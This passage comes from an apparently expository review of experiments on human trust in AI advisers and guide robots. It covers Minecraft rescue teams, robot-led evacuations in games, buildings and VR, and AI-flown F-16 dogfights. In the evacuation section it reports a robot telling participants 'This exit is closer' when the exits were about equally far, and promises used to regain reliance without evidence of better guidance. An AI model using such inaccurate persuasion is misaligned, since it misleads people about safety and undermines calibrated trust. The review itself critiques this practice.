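| Medic | Treats victims | Each victim's type of injury | Medium |
| Engineer | Clears rubble | Which rooms may collapse | Slow |
| Transporter | Moves victims quickly | Whether a room contains a victim | Fast |

Suppose the transporter detects a victim behind some rubble. The engineer has to clear a path and warn the others if the room is unstable. The medic then diagnoses the victim, and if the injury is critical, a second player must stay close while the medic treats it. Someone then has to carry the victim to the evacuation point for that type of injury. Delivering the victim to the wrong point doesn't count as a rescue, so whoever carries the victim needs to know the medic's diagnosis.

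Players talked over a voice link and placed marker blocks that also appeared on a shared map. Each team played two 17-minute missions, with the first two minutes for planning. New rubble fell during the first mission, and the shared map went blank for a time during the second.

Six research groups each built an adviser. The advisers had no body in the game and could not rescue anyone, because DARPA wanted them to help with teamwork and not with the rescue itself. They had access to the players' actions, markers and fields of view, and to surveys the players had filled in beforehand, but not to the locations of undiscovered victims. They sent typed messages to one, two or all three players.

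### From an unanswered request to a message

An adviser built at the University of Southern California (USC) turns events in the game into advice. The game publishes every event on a data feed, and a separate program from Cornell University uses the feed to count the open requests between each pair of players. Once a player has left at least two requests from the same teammate open and satisfied none, the adviser can send a message pointing this out. For example, it can do so when the medic has twice asked the engineer for help and the engineer has responded to neither request.

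The adviser then calculates whether the message is worth sending. Like the robot in Wang and colleagues' hostage-search game, it uses a partially observable Markov decision process, but its hidden facts are qualities of the team, such as coordination and motivation. The adviser estimates these from the data and chooses the message with the highest expected improvement. Its designers set the links between these quantities by hand, with what they call "a great deal of guesswork".

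In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) let the adviser send each type of message only once per mission so that they could compare the team's behaviour before and after it. In 12 of the 18 missions where the adviser sent the message, players left requests unanswered less often afterwards.

This is weak evidence that the message worked. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 12 decreases out of 18 would occur about 12% of the time. The adviser also intervened when lapses had become frequent, and a better period tends to follow an unusually bad one even without a message.

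A similar message did much worse. The adviser suggested that someone help when a player had at least five open requests in total, but the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that the message may have been irrelevant to the teams' plans, since the number of these requests was barely correlated with the final score. Open requests might also pile up as a mission goes on, whatever the adviser does. We cannot tell from the counts for either message whether players read it, believed it or had time to act on it.

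### Mission scores with and without an adviser

Of the 113 teams in Study 3, 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had an AI adviser, with 14 teams for each of the six AIs. The human adviser watched the missions on video, which showed much the same information as the AIs received. The AI advisers were working programs, and one of their messages was "Hello from the agent". Bendell and colleagues do not report checking whether players believed they were dealing with a machine.

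After each mission, players rated how dependable and how reasonable their adviser was. These ratings are the closest this analysis comes to measuring trust in the adviser. Study 3 also had a measure labeled trust, taken from Cornell's count of satisfied requests, but it concerned trust between the human teammates.

The researchers classified each team as high or low in "taskwork potential" and "teamwork potential". They based the first on gaming experience, sense of direction and a skills test, and the second on social skills and attitudes to groups. Teams with low taskwork potential and high teamwork potential rated their AI advisers as the most reasonable, but scored lowest in the second mission.

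The researchers compared 53 teams that were either high or low in both kinds of potential to test whether advice improved scores. The type of adviser made no significant difference overall (p = 0.382), but its effect depended on the team's potential (p = 0.019). Low-potential teams scored higher with a human or AI adviser than with none, while AI advice may have lowered the scores of high-potential teams. Teams without an adviser also lost more time because players got trapped in collapsing rooms (p = 0.005).

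The evidence of a benefit for low-potential teams comes from very few cases. If the 53 teams had the same mix of advisers as the whole study, only about seven had no adviser, and perhaps three or four of those had low potential. One or two unusually bad teams could have produced much of the difference.

Pynadath and colleagues note that even the human adviser did not significantly improve performance in the complete set of experiments. Teams with the USC adviser had the lowest mission scores, but they had generally scored lower on game skill tests before the missions, and their adviser sent the fewest messages.

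Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, looked for such imbalances in transcripts of the teams' conversations. They sorted the missions into eight patterns of communication and ranked these by average score. The top three patterns accounted for 16 of the 28 missions without an adviser but only 9 of the 28 with the USC adviser. The researchers concluded that stronger teams had ended up without an adviser, which could hide a benefit of advice.

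But these conversations happened during the missions, so the advice could have changed them. In the same paper, teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between communication patterns differently from teams with no adviser, while teams with a human adviser did not differ significantly. The skill tests are better evidence of which teams started out stronger, because players took them before receiving any advice.

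### Praise, guesses and useful facts

The AI advisers sent 2,067 messages in total, according to *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023). Two further papers examined whether the kind of message was related to the team's score. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) looked at information, status updates and encouragement. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) looked at messages containing guesses about what a player was thinking or needed.

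| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation between the team's share of these messages and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "there are currently 5 stabilized victims that need transport" | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Status update | "There are 3 minutes left." | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | "Great job adapting your behavior!" | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| Guess about a player | "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim" | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |

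Some of the encouragement was probably annoying. In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

Still, the correlations do not show that praise harmed teams or that information helped them. The advisers reacted to what teams did, so struggling and successful teams may have received different messages. The advisers also differed in how they gave advice, so teams that received a lot of praise may have received different advice in other ways.

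Among teams with the USC adviser, those that received a larger share of reminders to use marker blocks placed fewer markers (r = −0.60). Bendell and colleagues interpret this as the reminders reducing marker use. Such correlations can be misleading, however, because an adviser has most reason to remind players about markers when they are not placing any.

### Commands from a human posing as an AI

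Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance how the adviser will communicate. *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) did this in two phases, using a similar Minecraft rescue task in which players could switch roles during the mission.

The first phase was a Wizard of Oz study with 54 people in 18 teams. A researcher played the AI, and the advice appeared as text beside a map. Some messages were commands, such as "go to the library", and others gave information, such as that more of the map needed exploring. The paper does not report whether players believed the adviser was an AI.

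Two people used recordings to classify each response as following the advice, not following it or discussing it. Players followed information more often than commands (p < 0.01). Amresh and colleagues suggest that players may have trusted the adviser to know about the map but not to give orders, or that experienced players preferred their own judgement.

The wording of the advice may also explain the difference. A player can follow "go to the library" only by going there, but searching almost any new area counts as following a remark that more of the map needs exploring. Players could therefore appear to follow the information while doing what they had already planned.

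In the second phase, the adviser was a real program with fixed rules. For example, the program reminded an engineer who had broken no rubble for 30 seconds, and if the engineer then broke some, it sent "Good job getting back on track!" Four teams each played 24 games over four weeks. The program sent advice unprompted in one condition and only on request in the other.

The adviser sent an average of 26.4 messages per game when it gave advice unprompted and 6.8 when it gave advice on request. Neither the share of advice that players followed nor the number of victims saved differed significantly between the two conditions, but with only four teams, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. About halfway through, several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough, which left them little use for strategic advice.

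### Combat vehicles that break down

Another Minecraft experiment, from 2022, measured trust more directly. Each of its 22 teams had two operators and a coordinator. The operators each supervised a remotely controlled combat vehicle on a scouting mission, while the coordinator followed over Zoom. The vehicles' autonomous functions were another Wizard of Oz arrangement, in which two hidden experimenters alerted operators to possible infantry and zoomed in on it. The published account does not report whether the operators believed that software was doing this.

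The experimenters scripted a serious breakdown in the third of six phases and a loss of vision in the sixth. After every phase, the 44 operators rated how much they could rely on their vehicle, their teammates and the team as a whole, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Phase 2 | Phase 3 (breakdown) | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 (loss of vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator's vehicle | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
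| Second operator's vehicle | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |
| Team, rated by first operator | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Team, rated by second operator | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.41 | 6.50 | 6.59 |

Trust in the vehicles fell after the breakdown and recovered by phase 5. Trust in the team did not change significantly, so asking only about the team would have missed the drop.

In 18 of the 22 teams, the second operator's vehicle broke down and the first operator had to help it. The researchers nevertheless concluded that only the first operators lost trust in their vehicles, perhaps because those vehicles had to do the extra work. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because both groups' trust ratings fell and the difference between the two patterns was not statistically significant.

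The breakdowns were mechanical, so the lower ratings may reflect the vehicles' condition more than distrust of their autonomous functions. The researchers analysed only ratings, which cannot show whether operators stopped acting on the vehicles' alerts.

### Why a team might ignore its adviser

Researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust, as the Cornell program did for requests between teammates, but a team may have good reasons to ignore an adviser it trusts.

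The advice may come too late. In Study 3, one message that began "You just missed marking that last room" appeared after the player had left it. Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on ASIST, told ASU News that the AI's ability to give the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

Advice may also be redundant, since a player who needs help with a critical victim probably knows it already, or impractical, for example if the medic would have to abandon one victim to reach another. Players in the Wizard of Oz phase sometimes started to follow advice but had to change their plans on the way. Amresh and colleagues counted these attempts as compliance, but a program that logged only completed actions would have counted them as refusals.

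Suppose an adviser sends 20 messages, of which five are late, three are impractical and four recommend what the team is already doing. A team that trusted the adviser completely would appear to comply with 12 messages (60%), while one that never read them would still appear to comply with four (20%).

In the house-search game, one person received the advice and made the decision, but in a team it may be unclear whose trust compliance reflects. If the adviser asks everyone to help the medic, one player should usually go while the other keeps searching. A researcher could record this as the team complying, even if the player who kept searching distrusted the adviser and would have refused to go.

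A better measure would count only advice that was timely, practical and different from what the team was about to do. Experimenters could also have the adviser withhold a random half of its messages, then compare what players do next with and without them. This would show whether the messages changed behaviour, but the experimenters would still have to ask players whether trust was the reason.

### Recruiting people who already play Minecraft

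Team experiments are often small because it is hard to get several people together at once. The ASIST researchers recruited players through Minecraft competitions and virtual hackathons, with awards for high performers. For Study 4, they collected 1,160 games, which ASU News calls the largest public dataset on human-AI teams.

In Study 4, teams of three disposed of bombs with coloured tools. No player could carry all three colours, so some bombs required help from a teammate. Two new AI advisers sent pop-up messages, and players chose from a list of prepared replies. The advisers were real programs, and the questionnaire referred to "the AI Advisor", so players had been told that it was a machine, though they may not all have believed it.

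*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 completed games by 276 people. Higher-scoring teams rated their own teamwork more highly, but scores had no notable effect on ratings of the adviser, including its trustworthiness. Players may not have seen the adviser as part of the team or held it responsible for the result. Having an AI adviser did not clearly improve performance.

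The games provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because one person played 131 of them while many others played only once. The advisers also had no memory of players' earlier games, so they could give veterans advice meant for beginners, which the veterans might have been right to ignore.

Recruiting gamers also made the sample less representative. The average age in Study 4 was 20, and 233 of the 276 participants were male. In Amresh and colleagues' Wizard of Oz phase, 85% of participants regularly played video games and 71% played Minecraft. Experienced players can learn a complicated task quickly, but they may also be more willing than newcomers to reject advice about how to play.

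The players' expertise is in the game, whereas a rescue worker's is in real buildings and injuries. Rescue workers also have procedures, a chain of command and often colleagues they know well. They might follow an adviser more readily if their procedures required it, or less readily if a mistake could kill someone. The Minecraft results cannot show which is more likely.

The public data allow other researchers to check and extend the results. The Study 2 dataset contains about 2,100 files and 300 gigabytes. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, the dataset by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, includes surveys, audio, video, transcripts and a record of events in the game. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) used the transcripts. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) used an ASIST scenario to simulate teams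 of language models with high or low trust in one another, but these simulations are not evidence of how people would behave.

Researchers could also use the Study 3 recordings to judge which messages were late, redundant or impractical. Excluding those messages when calculating compliance would make it a better measure of trust.

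## Robot-guided evacuation in a web game, a building and virtual reality

The Minecraft experiments could not show how rescue workers would treat an adviser in a real building. Research on evacuation robots, which lead people to an exit in an emergency, tests more directly whether game results transfer. One group of researchers tested such a robot in web games and then in a real building with smoke and alarms. Many people in the games abandoned a robot that had guided them badly, but all 26 people in the main experiment in the building followed the robot, although half had just seen it make mistakes.

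Exit signs can't change with the emergency, and announcements may be wrong. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* cites the World Trade Center in 2001, where announcements told people to return to their desks. A robot could steer people away from a blocked exit, but a faulty one could steer them into danger. Robots will therefore save lives only if people follow their correct directions and refuse their wrong ones.

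### A maze with three kinds of guide

For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) used the Unity game engine to build mazes that looked like office floors. They recruited players through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person played two rounds in different mazes and decided before each round whether to have a robot guide.

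The robot behaved in one of three ways:

- The efficient robot went straight to the exit, which took up to 30 seconds.
- The circuitous robot tried many wrong routes and reached the exit after about 90 seconds.
- The incorrect robot went to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but players did not know that it would.

The researchers chose failures that players could recognise. In pilot tests, they also tried robots that drove in circles, searched everywhere except the exit, or kept bumping into a wall just short of it. Players were slow to realise that these robots had failed, and some followed the searching robot for more than 15 minutes. The main results therefore show how people respond to obvious failures, and people would probably abandon a robot less readily if its failure were harder to see.

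In the first experiment, 106 people played for a bonus of $1 per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The researchers told players that people without a robot typically earned about 50 cents, so following a robot that took a roundabout route was worse than going alone. In the end, they paid everyone the full bonus.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Each round ended after 60 seconds, with a countdown in the middle of the screen.

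After each round, players could agree or disagree with the statement "I trusted the robot when I made my decision", or answer that trust was not involved. The table covers the 90 people in each experiment who used the robot in the first round. Of these, 30 had an efficient robot and 60 had a circuitous or incorrect one.

| Second round | Money, after good guidance | Money, after poor guidance | Survival, after good guidance | Survival, after poor guidance |
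|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again | 83% | 70% | 97% | 50% |
| Reported trusting it | 80% | 40% | 90% | About 35% |

Poor guidance reduced the share of players who reported trusting the robot by 53 percentage points in both experiments, from about 93% to 40% in the money version. Reliance fell much less consistently. After the robot had failed them, only half of the people playing for survival used it again, but 70% of those playing for money did, not significantly fewer than the 83% who used the efficient robot again.

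Players' comments help explain why some people used a robot they didn't trust. In the money version, 20 of the 60 people with a poor guide used it again without reporting trust, and 12 of them said they were curious. Only about half of all players in that version ranked money as their main motivation, and the rest chose time or fun. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small bonuses may be a poor way to create risk in studies of trust.

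However, the two experiments differed in more than the story. The survival robot had arms and signs that identified it as an emergency guide. The time limit also made its failures worse. A circuitous robot took about 90 seconds to reach the exit, so a player who followed it all the way in the money version got out but lost the bonus, while one who did so in the survival version ran out of time and "died". More people may have abandoned the survival robot because following it led to a worse result, whether or not they felt more danger.

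Players in the survival version were also warier in the first round, when 70% used the robot, compared with 85% in the money version. Many who refused it said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The researchers took such comments as evidence that people treated the emergency seriously, although some players compared it to getting a high score.

### How closely trust matched use

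The paper reports that the correlation between trusting the robot and using it was 0.745 in the second round of the survival version and 0.422 in the second round of the money version. These are phi coefficients, which measure how closely two yes-or-no answers go together on a scale from −1 to 1.

Both figures, like the correlation in Missile Command, may be inflated because they pool people who met good and bad agents. Here, the published counts allow a check. Among the 60 people who had a poor guide, the correlation is about 0.67 in the survival version and 0.39 in the money version. Trust and reliance therefore went together even among people whose robot had failed, at least in the survival version.

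But players reported their trust after the round, so someone who had refused the robot's guidance might have said they hadn't trusted it simply because that was consistent with their choice. Asking before the choice would have avoided this problem, though it might have influenced the choice.

The kind of failure made no clear difference. In the money version, 21 of the 30 people with a circuitous robot, which eventually found the exit, used it again, as did 21 of the 30 with an incorrect one. The survival results were also similar. With only 30 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

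### Apologies and promises in a virtual office

A robot that has made a mistake may still be the best guide available the next time. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether such a robot could persuade people to follow it again. Online players followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour around another room. They then saw on-screen text announcing a fire alarm and had 30 seconds to get out by any route.

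The robot guided players towards an unmarked exit. A marked emergency exit was about the same distance away, and players could also go back to the main entrance. Those who refused the robot usually followed a sign, whereas in the maze they had to search alone.

Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed the robot in the emergency. Of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour and made no attempt to repair trust, 24% did.

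In other groups, the robot took the detour and then displayed a message in a speech bubble, either when it reached the meeting room or during the emergency.

| Message | When it appeared | Did more people follow than without a message? |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | At the meeting room | No significant increase |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | At the meeting room | No significant increase |
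| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | Yes |
| An apology for the slow trip to the meeting room | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | Yes |

An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, so the messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot should wait to apologize or make a promise until it next needs someone's trust.

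The evidence for this advice is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the late and early apologies could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). The experiment also varied more than the timing of the promises, because the early promise was about "next time", which may never come, and the late one was a commitment about "this time", the present emergency.

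The researchers also excluded 131 people who could not identify the message afterwards. This check could apply only to people who had been shown a message, so it removed inattentive players from the message groups but probably left some in the comparison group. The messages may work less well in a real evacuation than in the study, because many people would not notice them.

A robot can also win back people's reliance without making their trust better calibrated. A promise gives them no evidence that the robot has become a better guide. The claim that its exit was closer was inaccurate, since the two exits were about equally far away, but many players accepted it without checking. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot whose directions differed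 from the movement of a simulated crowd. These techniques could save people who wrongly distrust a good robot, but they could also persuade people to follow a bad one into danger.

### Smoke in a real building

In 2016, Robinette, Howard, Wagner and two colleagues reported a similar experiment in a real building. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the true purpose of the research. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which makes this a Wizard of Oz study.

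For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway the volunteer had entered through, which had exit signs.

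All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain the contrast with the virtual office. If each person had a 24% chance of following the robot after a detour, the probability that all 13 would follow it would be less than one in 100 million.

Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so their choice of exit could not show whether the earlier mistakes had affected trust. Some of the 13 may have trusted the robot less, but still enough to follow it.

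The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-ups with different failures. For several of them, the robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way during the emergency.

R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers. Subtracting the main experiment's figures from these totals gives the results of the follow-ups.

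| | Followed the robot | Waited with the robot | Left by the marked exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Follow-ups | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| All volunteers | 37 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. These groups were too small to give reliable rates, but the results suggest that people pay more attention to what a robot is doing now than to what it did earlier.

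The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. This is plausible, but the volunteers may have followed the robot without trusting it. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so going towards the back of the building may have looked safer. The experiment had no comparison group without a robot, so it cannot show how many people would have gone that way anyway. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, and some may have assumed that following the robot was still part of their task.

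### What differed between the games and the building

The building experiment changed much more than the robot's physical form.

| | Web maze, survival version | Virtual office | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the robot failed | In an earlier emergency round | Before the alarm | Before the alarm |
| Time pressure | 60-second countdown | 30-second countdown | Smoke and an alarm |
| Robot's presence | On a screen | On a screen | In the same hallway |
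| Alternative to the robot | Search alone for the only exit | A marked exit about as near, or the way in | The marked doorway used to come in |
| Participants | Online workers | Online workers | Mostly college students |
| Relied on the robot after poor guidance | 50% | 24% | 13 of 13 |

The timing of the failure can't explain the discrepancy by itself. It could explain the difference between the maze and the building, because people might forgive a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting if they expect it to behave differently in an emergency. But the robot in the virtual office also failed on the way to a meeting, and even fewer people followed it.

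The mere presence of a marked exit cannot explain the difference either, since the virtual office also had one. But the building's marked exit, though familiar, lay beyond the smoke, while the office players had no smoke to avoid and could follow a nearby sign.

Time pressure, the robot's presence and the type of participant all changed together, so the data can't separate their effects. The countdown could have mattered because a slow escape was fatal. Someone with 30 seconds to escape should worry about a robot that has taken a detour, while someone facing smoke without a visible clock may care more about going in a safe direction than about losing a little time.

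A physical robot may also be harder to ignore than one on a screen, but people don't always follow it. Wagner describes an experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. The evacuees were in a crowd, so they could follow one another instead.

A student inside the researchers' building may feel more obliged to cooperate with them than an online worker, who can ignore a robot at home without anyone watching. The instructions in the virtual office also encouraged players to decide for themselves. Just before the alarm, players had to say whether the robot had done a good job, and the researchers then told them that their pay did not depend on which route they chose. Being asked about the robot's performance could have reminded them of the detour, much as frequent trust ratings might make players of the house-search game notice more failures.

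People in the building were also more likely to follow a robot that had made no mistakes (all 13 did, compared with 71% in the virtual office). At least part of the discrepancy may therefore come from a general tendency to follow the robot in the building, rather than a greater willingness there to forgive its errors. Because everyone in the building followed the robot, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

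Robinette and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the building or the games produced behaviour closer to that in a real emergency. Online players were safe at home and could not smell smoke. But the people in the building may have been reassured by knowing that they were in a study, and researchers cannot ethically remove that reassurance by putting them in a real fire.

### A virtual copy of a physical evacuation

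The preprint *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a later experiment that compared VR with a physical building more directly by recreating an earlier physical study in VR. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. In both settings, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearby, familiar ones.

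Exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot corresponded closely between VR and the physical building. The researchers matched the environments and the procedure, so this result supports VR more strongly than the contrast between the web games and the 2016 experiment counts against it.

The preprint's abstract does not name the physical study, but the procedure matches the one in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). Participants earned $50 and did not know there would be an emergency. A robot led each participant to a room and used its arms to direct them to a cubicle, where they began to read. Four minutes later, an experimenter set off smoke alarms, and the robot gestured towards the door and tried to lead the participant to the more distant exit. As in 2016, a person controlled the robot remotely.

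That paper analyses one condition with 14 people, 12 of whom followed the robot. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider study of 112 people, some alone and some in groups. About 95% of them followed the robot's guidance.

The VR experiment appears to copy a procedure in which the robot makes no mistake before the alarm. The agreement between VR and the building therefore applies to a robot that people have no particular reason to distrust, whereas in the unexplained result from 2016 the robot had just guided them badly.

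| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Web game, virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Building, 2016 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Building, 2023 | About 95% | No earlier error in the matching procedure |
| VR copy | Close to the physical result | No earlier error described |

If almost everyone follows a robot that has behaved well, two settings can look alike even if people in one of them would stop following it after a single mistake. Suppose that 95% of people follow a good robot both in VR and in a building, but that after the robot takes a detour, 40% follow it in VR and 95% in the building. An experiment without a detour would miss this difference.

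Earlier comparisons of VR with physical evacuations also suggest that a match in one situation may not hold in another. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes a study of how smoke affected people's choice of exit in a physical hotel and a virtual one shown on an ordinary screen. People made similar choices in both hotels in some scenarios but not in others. The same review describes a later study with headsets and 360-degree video that found similar exit choices in both settings, though its authors still called for further validation.

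The preprint's abstract also gives no sample sizes, so, as with the Hanabi scores, it is unclear how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

The researchers also used movements recorded in VR to predict where people would walk in the physical building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. This suggests that people moved in similar ways in the two settings. But a model can very accurately predict the path of someone following a robot without predicting whether they would follow it after a mistake. Two people in the physical study did not follow the robot, and Nayyar and colleagues left them out of their movement model.

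### Virtual emergencies in which the robot errs first

Some VR experiments include an earlier failure. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which participants meet a physical robot, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the same laboratory, with a virtual copy of the robot in the same place. This could carry some of the physical robot's presence into the simulation, which neither the web games nor the virtual falls in the APL escape rooms could do.

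The robot takes the participant on a tour of university buildings. In the first building, it tells them they can leave by any exit and asks them to lead the way out. In a later building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. An emergency then begins, either a fire or an attack by a gunman.

In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), the robot gives bad advice during the attack. It tells participants to hide when they could escape through nearby exits, and finally tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman. In a comparison condition, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. This shows what people do without the robot's advice, which the 2016 experiment could not show. Participants have also practised leaving without the robot, so they are less likely to follow it just because they think the simulation requires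 it.

Early results suggest that people in VR often follow a robot they have seen make mistakes. According to UC Merced, where Holbrook works, over half of the participants in one study delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. Participants were also more likely to follow humanoid robots. These results aren't directly comparable with the 24% in the virtual office, because hiding from a gunman is a different decision from choosing an exit in a fire. Staying put may also seem sensible to someone who hears shots in the hallway.

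The design also lacks a comparison group whose robot guided well, because every participant sees the robot's two errors. The experiment can show whether people take the same actions more often with a faulty robot's guidance than alone, but not how much the errors reduced their willingness to follow it.

Holbrook and colleagues have also begun adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries painful. Pain would give participants a real reason to avoid a bad decision, unlike the loss of a game character. Adding pain would not show whether the stakes caused the difference between the web office and the building, because the participants, the clock and the robot's presence also differed.

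To settle that, researchers would need to draw participants from one group and randomly assign each person to a physical building or a virtual copy, and to a robot that had guided well or badly. Both settings would need the same alarm, smoke, exits and time limit. If poor guidance made people less likely to follow the robot only in the virtual copy, the setting would be responsible. If it made little difference in either setting, the countdown or the online participants would be more likely explanations for the earlier results. A few dozen people would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between the virtual office and the building.

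## Air combat from the simulator to live flight

Test pilots accept real danger as part of their work, unlike the volunteers in the evacuation experiments. In 2019, DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that has studied pilots' trust in AI in both simulators and jets. The long-term aim is for one pilot to direct a wider battle while software manoeuvres the aircraft. According to DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, this is possible only if pilots can trust the software in complex combat.

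ACE's best-known flights provide evidence of how well the software flies outside a simulator. But the evidence on whether pilots trust it there comes from smaller experiments, and in some of these a human flew the aircraft on the software's behalf.

### From a simulated contest to a real F-16

ACE's test problem is the dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated F-16 contest that APL ran for DARPA. *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), a briefing by Javorsek, the programme's manager, outlines the format. The agents fought government-supplied AI on the first day and one another on the second. On the third day, the best agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

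The human pilot was the agent's opponent and never had to rely on it, so the result is evidence of the agent's skill but not of anyone's trust in it. Winning in a simulator also doesn't guarantee success in an aircraft. Javorsek warned in Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* that earlier AI systems had performed poorly in this transition because some relied too heavily on quirks of the simulation.

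DARPA had planned to try the agents in small aircraft first, but went straight to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it against simulated adversaries. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

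The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the X-62A fought human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never did during the dogfights. Officials would not disclose how often the AI won (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024).

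These flights show that a learned agent can control a real fighter in a dogfight, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly, an agent that fails on 13% of flights would have had about a 5% chance of doing the same. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the course of the flights, so they did not all test the same agent. Before the flights began, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) raised the shortage of data, contrasting the one or two aircraft available for such tests with the 275 million miles a self-driving car would need to drive to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver.

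The unused switch is also poor evidence of trust. A safety pilot's job is to watch the AI and be ready to take over, and a pilot who does this throughout a flight may never need to intervene. Trust would matter more if the pilot had to look away to do another task.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in 2024 as it manoeuvred against another F-16 for about an hour. Fortune (2024) reports that afterwards he was willing to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. Skilful manoeuvring is little evidence of good judgement about when to fire, so his trust had poor specificity in Lee and See's sense.

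*Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (Defense One, 2026) describes a test in late 2025 in which the AI in an X-62A evaded a simulated missile without the pilot's help. By July 2026, an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 converted under the VENOM programme, with a pilot aboard to monitor it. Even so, James Valpiani, who managed the next stage of the research, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. The published accounts of these flights do not include measurements of pilots' trust.

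### Trust cues in a virtual cockpit

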